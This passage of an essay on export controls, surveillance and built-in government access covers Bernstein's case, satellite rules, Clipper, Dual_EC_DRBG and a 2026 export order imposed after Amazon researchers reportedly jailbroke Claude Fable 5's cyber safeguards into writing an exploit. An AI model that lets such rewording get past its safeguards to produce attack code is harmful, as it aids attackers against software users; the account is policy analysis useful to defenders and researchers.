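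The export rules were one cause among several. FREAK also needed a browser bug, Logjam needed a badly designed protocol, and both needed administrators who had never turned off an obsolete setting. Browser makers fixed the flaws within weeks or months, and nobody has reported criminals using either attack on a large scale. But there would have been no 512-bit option to exploit if the government had not required one. The people at risk included Americans, even though the rules had always let them use strong encryption. They were still at risk fifteen years after the government repealed the limits, because officials had no way to remove the software that companies had written to comply with them.

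### Bernstein's case and the end of the limits

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented, and its source code. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. In 1995, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he sued, arguing that the rules violated his right to free speech.

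The government argued that it was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. Its own decisions made that distinction hard to follow. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a textbook containing printed encryption code, then refused a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is a language that programmers read, and that the Constitution protects it as speech.

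In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to the licensing procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set them no firm deadline, and did not give a scientist they refused a prompt hearing before a judge. American courts have long held that the government may not require permission to speak under such conditions. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, without deciding whether the encryption rules were constitutional. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003.

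President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department in 1996. For a few years Commerce let companies export products with somewhat longer keys if they promised to build a way for the government to recover the keys. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review. People who published their source code only had to notify the government. Bernstein's victory contributed to the change, as did several years of lobbying by software companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors.

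### Communications satellites

While the government was loosening its controls on encryption, Congress tightened those on satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed into a hillside moments after launch. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, took part in a review of the accident. A House committee later concluded that American advice after this and earlier failures had made Chinese rockets more reliable, and that China could use the same knowledge in its missiles. Loral paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

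The Commerce Department had controlled exports of commercial communications satellites. Congress ordered them moved to the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the president's power to move them back. A manufacturer now needed the State Department's approval even to discuss technical details with a customer or insurer in an allied country. A European company that put one controlled American component into its satellite also needed American permission to sell or launch it.

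According to the Satellite Industry Association, American companies received about 63 per cent of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the years before the transfer and just over 40 per cent by the mid-2000s. Another widely quoted industry estimate puts the American share at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. The estimates apparently count different satellites, but both show a steep fall.

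It is much less clear how much of the fall the controls caused. The American share in the late 1990s was unusually high because US companies were then building large satellite fleets for telephone networks such as Iridium. The telephone businesses soon went bankrupt, and the collapse of telecommunications shares after 2000 cut orders for everyone. European manufacturers were also merging and improving, with help from their governments. Many of the figures came from trade associations that wanted the rules changed and had little reason to dwell on these other causes.

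The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without export-controlled American parts and advertised it as free of the American rules. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, so the controls had helped to create a product whose selling point was that Washington could not block it. Yet in 2013 Aeroflex, an American supplier, paid to settle charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences, and some of those parts had ended up in the supposedly exempt satellites. Thales abandoned the line. Avoiding American technology was harder than the critics of the controls had assumed.

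In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most commercial communications satellites could come off the Munitions List without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to move them, and the new rules took effect in late 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. Lawmakers had reacted to a leak of knowledge to one country by restricting sales to every country, and the restriction took fourteen years to correct because they had written it into a statute.

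### The rule on intrusion software

The control on hacking tools began with a complaint from human rights groups. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict the trade.

The members needed a technical definition of the product, so they defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections and then extracts data or makes the computer run outside instructions. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The definition fits spyware well, but it also fits the short program an honest researcher writes to prove that a browser flaw is real.

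The American version, which BIS proposed in May 2015, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Security companies might have needed permission to sell the tools they used to test customers' defences. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher might have needed a licence to explain an unpatched flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal that summer.

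In 2017 the Wassenaar countries agreed to exempt the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyber incidents. BIS issued a new rule in 2021, effective March 2022. It lets most security companies and researchers work without a licence, but keeps stricter limits for certain government customers and for buyers the exporter knows to be planning unauthorised hacking. Controls can also work against their original targets. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general licence, so the company had to ask permission for each sale outside Europe. BIS avoided repeating the encryption mistake because it published a draft and gave the people the rule would have harmed two months to explain the problem.

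### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them find and repair flaws in their software. Fable was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

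Within three days, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Officials had reason to take the warning seriously, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a day of frantic calls.

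At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic supplied Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain the danger. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

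A senior official explained the controls to Fox Business by saying that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The administration had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order on AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

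People close to Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. They told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known.

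Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

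On the public evidence, the jailbreak was probably minor. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, which AI Village, in *On Fable and Export Controls*, said it had helped to draft. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its own analysis. Fox Business reported a more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

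Officials did not have that evidence on 12 June. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the argument that if a jailbreak may give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. An attacker could do lasting damage in the weeks a proper inquiry might take. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) cites anonymous sources on a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos.

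This is a decent argument for a short suspension, but it does not explain a ban by nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, the order would have left an unrepaired Fable available to every US citizen and shut out foreign engineers who might have helped repair it.

Because the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic, some people suspected the order was revenge. Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

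### The terms of restoration

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he removed the controls on Fable as well, and Anthropic restored public access to it the next day. Mythos remained available only to approved organisations.

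In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power to help with the tests. Most of this resembles the voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was keeping its main product off the market.

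Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It mistakenly flags more ordinary programming and debugging than the old one, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable less useful to people defending computer systems. Finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, a difficulty BIS also met in 2015.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the ban but wrote on LinkedIn that it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The next company to receive such a letter will not know what evidence the government needs or which concessions will satisfy it. The Atlantic Council and Rasser want Congress to replace these private negotiations with a formal review process.

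### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable's users send questions and receive answers, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines whether this access counts as an export and finds the government's position weak.

The difficulty is that a deemed export, under the Commerce Department's rules, requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The definition of a deemed export even excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Someone chatting with Fable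 sees much less than someone who has a copy of a program's object code.

The order cited a military intelligence rule that covers countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all non-Americans without explaining which intelligence use he had in mind. In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce to identify every legal authority it was relying on and to explain how it had evaluated the models.

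Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. It means asking a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train another. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic can hardly dismiss the danger, since it has often complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. The *Review* answers that such laborious copying resembles working backwards from object code, which the rules do not treat as a release. That seems a correct reading of the present rules, but it also suggests that they are out of date.

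Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible and distinguishes three things it might be trying to control. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. Controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any customers. The second is the model's answers. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, which is the third and hardest case, and did not mention particular answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein thinks it did so because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

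On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export laws. It also argues that a model's answers are informational materials, like books and films, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

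Bernstein's case offers Legion some support. In 1999 the appeals judges objected to unlimited discretion, missing deadlines and the lack of a prompt hearing, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and set out no standard for a licence. But that opinion no longer has legal force, and it concerned a scientist who wanted others to read his work, whereas a court might well see access to Fable as an ordinary commercial service. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

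If the government is right, it can require any American AI company, by confidential letter, to ask permission before a foreigner uses its product. Few companies can check nationality, so the government could in effect switch a model off. If Legion is right, the export rules cover a frontier model's weights but not the way most people use the model, and the government would need some other law to respond to a really dangerous jailbreak.

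## Monitoring and built-in government access

In June 2026 Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A government that wants to stop only certain people has to know who is using a technology and what they are doing with it. It can monitor from outside, by having phone companies or cloud providers hand over customer records, or it can make manufacturers build in access for officials, so that an investigator with a court order can open any unit they have sold. Unlike outside monitoring, built-in access changes the product for every buyer, including the great majority whom no official will ever investigate.

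### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that let the government decrypt calls. To persuade AT&T to adopt it, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices. Matt Blaze, who was then starting out at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

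The government announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, in which the government or its agents hold copies of the keys that decrypt private messages. Manufacturers who used the chip could sell strong encryption abroad, which the export rules otherwise prevented.

Each call had its own 80-bit session key. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, and the government kept a copy in two shares, each held by a different agency. Before a conversation began, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting tampering (16 bits). Before sending the field, the chip encrypted all of it with a family key that all Clipper chips shared.

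To listen to a call, the police recorded it along with its access field. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and sent it to the two agencies. Each agency returned its share, a string of bits that was useless alone, and the two strings together produced the unit key. With the unit key, the police could recover the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

In 1994, Blaze showed that people could use the NSA's cipher while sending a fake access field. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it lacked the sender's unit key, so it could not check the encrypted session key inside. It had to rely on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Using a data card with the same escrow system, which the NSA had given him, Blaze showed that a computer could try random fields until the card accepted one, usually after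 some 65,000 attempts. The other party's chip would then work normally, but police who opened the field would find nothing useful.

NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective and that using it was voluntary. AT&T pointed out that Blaze had tested the data card, and said that its telephones gave users no access to the field. Blaze's method let a skilled criminal use the NSA's strong cipher without the built-in wiretap access, but it did not expose honest users' calls to anyone. A less skilled criminal could buy some other encryption.

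Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and the devices cost more than $1,000 each. Software could already encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper required a special chip. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so buyers had to trust that it was strong. A growing database of every user's keys would have been an attractive target for spies. The government tried several versions of key escrow before it gave up and relaxed the export limits.

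The police had warned that they would lose the ability to wiretap without something like Clipper. In 2010, a decade after the limits ended, they encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze attributes this to the police adapting, mostly by getting messages from the computers at either end. Ordinary phones did not yet encrypt messages all the way from sender to recipient. By 2019, according to the courts' annual figures, investigators encountered encryption in several hundred wiretaps and could not decipher most of them. So the police were wrong about the 1990s, but they now lose evidence because there is no built-in access.

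### A random-number standard with a hidden key

The public knew that the government could decrypt Clipper communications, but users of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardized in 2006, could not tell whether anyone held a key to it.

Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A random number generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to compute an output and a new state. Dual_EC_DRBG does this with an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number, which means adding the point to itself that many times, is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible.

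The generator uses two public points, *P* and *Q*. When its state is *s*, it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *sQ*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next state. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can rebuild the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result reveals the generator's next state, and so every number it will produce from then on. The generator omits two bytes from each output, so the key holder has to test up to 65,536 candidates, which a computer can do quickly. As far as is publicly known, the output is secure against anyone who doesn't have *d*.

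Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had designed the weakness deliberately. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. Nobody has published a value of *d* for the standard's points.

By then the generator had been in products from Juniper Networks for five years. Juniper's NetScreen devices create encrypted links between offices, and the US government was among the customers. Juniper said in 2013 that its products were safe because it had chosen its own *Q* and passed the output through a second generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) examined dozens of versions of Juniper's software and found that the second generator never ran, because a programming error set a counter to its final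 value before the loop began. The same 2008 release lengthened a random number that the device sends openly at the start of each connection from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes a key holder needs to predict the generator's later output.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another. Juniper unknowingly shipped the intruder's version until December 2015, and anyone who knew the matching *d* could read customers' traffic. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by putting their own *Q* on a device they had bought and decrypting its connections. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a Chinese hacking group.

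It is still unclear whether anyone held the key to Juniper's original *Q*, so this may not be a case of an intruder taking over a government's access. But the intruder did not need that key, because Juniper had already built in the mechanism and the intruder could take it over by changing a few constants in the code. Adding such a mechanism to a product without one would have required much larger changes, which a reviewer might have noticed. Testing the output would not have revealed the change, because the output looks random to everyone who lacks *d*.

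### Keys Under Doormats

In 2014 and 2015 James Comey, the director of the FBI, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, called on technology companies to guarantee access to encrypted messages. Comey said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret back door. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, answered him in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argue that a computer cannot distinguish a lawful user of a key from a thief, so access made for one party is a weakness that others can use.

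Modern messaging programs delete each key after use, so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A government that wants to read old messages needs a key that lasts, and anyone who steals it can read them too. Government access also makes software more complicated, which leads to more flaws. The escrowed keys would be so valuable that the best foreign intelligence services would try to steal them. Engineers would normally protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but these precautions slow access, and the police want it quickly.

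Abelson and colleagues support this with cases from telephone networks, where governments had long required a wiretapping function. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of some 6,000 people over a decade. When the NSA tested telephone switches with built-in wiretapping, it found security problems in every one. A larger case followed in 2024, when the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies and reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps.

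Abelson and colleagues also ask which governments would get access. If Britain can demand access to an American messaging program, China can too, and a company that agrees to one request will find it hard to refuse the other.

These cases do not show how much risk government access adds, because hackers also break into systems without it. Abelson and colleagues also do not weigh that risk against the crimes that police could solve with access. They asked governments to publish a concrete design that outsiders could test, as Blaze had tested Clipper. The request is reasonable, because NSA engineers had missed, or accepted, a weakness that Blaze found with a sample card.

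### What governments and companies watch in AI

Most monitoring of AI so far has been external, and much of it concerns computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. The requirement would have affected a handful of companies and none of their users. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, which covers perhaps a few dozen companies.

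Cloud providers can see who rents large numbers of chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, as banks do, and report any who trained powerful models. The rule could have affected millions of accounts, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to rent chips they may not import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under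 an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Operators will have to find out who owns their large customers, but the rule does not require them to identify individuals or look at what anyone is computing.

Congress is also considering location checks on exported chips, to catch smuggling to China. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from the companies, or a signal from the chip. A server could use the signal to estimate distance by timing the chip's reply. Nothing travels faster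 than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately they could meet them. The bill allows "periodic" inspections, but Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The bill would affect the owners of exported AI chips, mostly companies. It was not yet law on 4 December, when *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional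 leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill.

A location signal is a limited form of built-in access because, on its own, it reveals only where a chip is, not what work it does. A chip that also accepted a shutdown command would be far more dangerous, since anyone who obtained or replaced the key could disable a data centre. Nvidia made this argument in an August 2025 blog post against "kill switches" that cited the Clipper chip.

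AI developers watch many more people than any of these measures would. Their classifiers check the conversations of hundreds of millions of users for signs of misuse, largely under the companies' own terms of service. The companies can then report suspicious users to governments. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity was one of the conditions for getting Fable 5 back online.

### Watching everybody

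In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for monitoring to its extreme. He suggests that some future discovery could make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would not survive under its present institutions. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city whatever the punishment. Censorship would work only temporarily, because other people would rediscover the method, and nobody could remove the materials from circulation. The remaining option is to stop each attacker while they are still preparing.

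Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and a human officer reviews anything suspicious and can send the police. He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he warns that such a system could protect tyrants and make people timid. But he regards the danger of a catastrophic discovery as a considerable reason to develop the capability. Such a discovery might leave only days to react, so he considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, which he admits would make oppression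 more likely. It would also be the largest system of built-in access anyone has conceived, and whoever took over the government or broke into the system would gain that access.

### How false alarms multiply

Even an honest government with a very good detector would have trouble watching everybody, because real attackers are so rare. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any actual system. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. If a fraction *p* of those it watches are guilty, the share of its alarms that are real is

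0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

Suppose 2 of 200 large data centres are hiding a forbidden training run, and one AI user in a million, the fraction Bostrom mentions, is planning an attack.

| Who is watched | Number | Real cases | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 200 | 2 | about 2 | about 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Users of an AI service | 100 million | 100 | 99 | about 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
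| The same users, with 100 times fewer false alarms | 100 million | 100 | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

Inspectors can visit four data centres in a week or two, but no police force can investigate a million people to find 99 plotters. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. On these numbers, even meeting that standard would require a detector that wrongly flags no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

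A second, independent check would remove many of the false alarms. The harm also depends on what follows an alarm. A wrongful arrest can ruin a life, which is far worse than losing a few minutes because a chatbot wrongly refused to answer a question. But real attackers try to look innocent, so a detector would probably catch fewer than 99 per cent of them. People also send many messages a day, and each one is another chance of a false alarm.

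### The case for watching only the largest sites

People who favour monitoring computing power can accept nearly all of this. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. An inspector can count the chips, read the power meters and learn which company is renting them without reading any messages. A false alarm leads to an audit of a large company, which has lawyers to contest it. Inspections and ownership checks also put nothing inside the product that an intruder could take over. Clipper and Juniper are therefore poor precedents for this kind of monitoring, and critics go too far when they cite them against every form of compute monitoring.

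Monitoring large computing sites is useful mainly for identifying who is training big models, and much less so for detecting who is misusing a finished one. The Chinese group that automated its hacking in late 2025 used a commercially available model, so counting chips would not have exposed it. Someone running an open-weight model on a few rented machines is equally hard to detect.

The number of sites worth watching may also grow. At a typical efficiency, the 760 or so chips in the November rule would need about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, so the government is already interested in much smaller customers than it was in 2023. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a regulator tracking that ability has to keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction brings in more universities and ordinary businesses, and a larger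 share of the alarms will be false.

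## Criminal penalties and the vetting of researchers

A government that discovers a forbidden training run or an unlicensed export can fine the company or cancel its licence, and can also prosecute the people responsible. The threat of prison matters most when a fine would not deter someone, such as an executive who expects to make a fortune by breaking the rule or an employee who plans to steal from a licensed employer. If preparing an attack is itself a crime, the police can step in before anyone gets hurt.

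Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, but laws differ in what prosecutors must prove. They may have to show that the accused meant to do harm, knew he was breaking the law, or only knew what he was doing. A lower standard makes it easier to convict a dangerous person who hides his purpose, but also an honest person who filled in the wrong form. Honest researchers probably respond more to the threat of prosecution than suicidal terrorists do, because researchers have careers to lose.

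Vetting is meant to keep dangerous people away from the technology. It requires officials to predict whether a person is dangerous, usually without a trial.

### Penalties for revealing atomic secrets

The Atomic Energy Act, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, bases the penalty for disclosing Restricted Data on intent. Anyone who discloses it in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would do so faces up to ten years. The offence applies whether or not the person obtained the information lawfully, so on the government's reading it could cover an amateur like Howard Morland as well as a weapons engineer.

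Until 1969 the maximum penalty for the intentional offence was death, but no court ever imposed it. The government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 under the Espionage Act of 1917, because their wartime spying came before the atomic law.

Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, but they have convicted spies under them. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer with a high-level clearance, tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to a foreign government, which gave his letter to the FBI. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than nineteen years in prison.

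### Oppenheimer and Qian

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), where he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the AEC suspended his security clearance. A three-man board heard the case in private for about four weeks the following spring. His lawyers had no clearances and could not read some of the documents the other side used. The FBI also listened to his conversations with them and passed reports to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who wanted Oppenheimer removed.

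The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against him. The AEC agreed by four to one in June 1954, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. The board had real grounds for concern, since he had friends and relatives in the Communist Party and admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But it also held his advice on the hydrogen bomb against him, so other advisers could see that they might lose their access for giving an unwelcome opinion.

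Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said the AEC had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations".

The United States lost more in the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked on secret American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, and the government withdrew his clearance. He denied the charge, and the government never publicly proved it. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him. They then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date.

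The government let Qian go in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China. The next year he became head of China's first missile research institute, and in 1966 China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China would surely have built missiles without Qian, because the Soviet Union supplied rockets and blueprints until 1960 and other scientists had returned from abroad. Still, officials who feared he might help a communist country had removed his main reasons for staying in America.

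### The rules on dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a trained microbiologist in Ohio with ties to a white supremacist group, used a faked laboratory letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. The supplier grew suspicious when Harris rang to complain about the delay, and the police found the unopened vials in his car. Stephen Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, explains that no law prevented anyone from acquiring plague, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse was then at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped design the rules that followed.

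From 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory that only kept its old stocks did not have to register. In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

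Congress closed the gap with two laws. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes cannot reasonably justify. It also barred "restricted persons" from select agents. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, these people now include convicted felons, people under indictment, fugitives, illegal drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the U.S. government lists as sponsors of terrorism. A law of June 2002 required everyone who holds a select agent to register, and gave the CDC and the Department of Agriculture the power to inspect. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, whatever the holder's intent.

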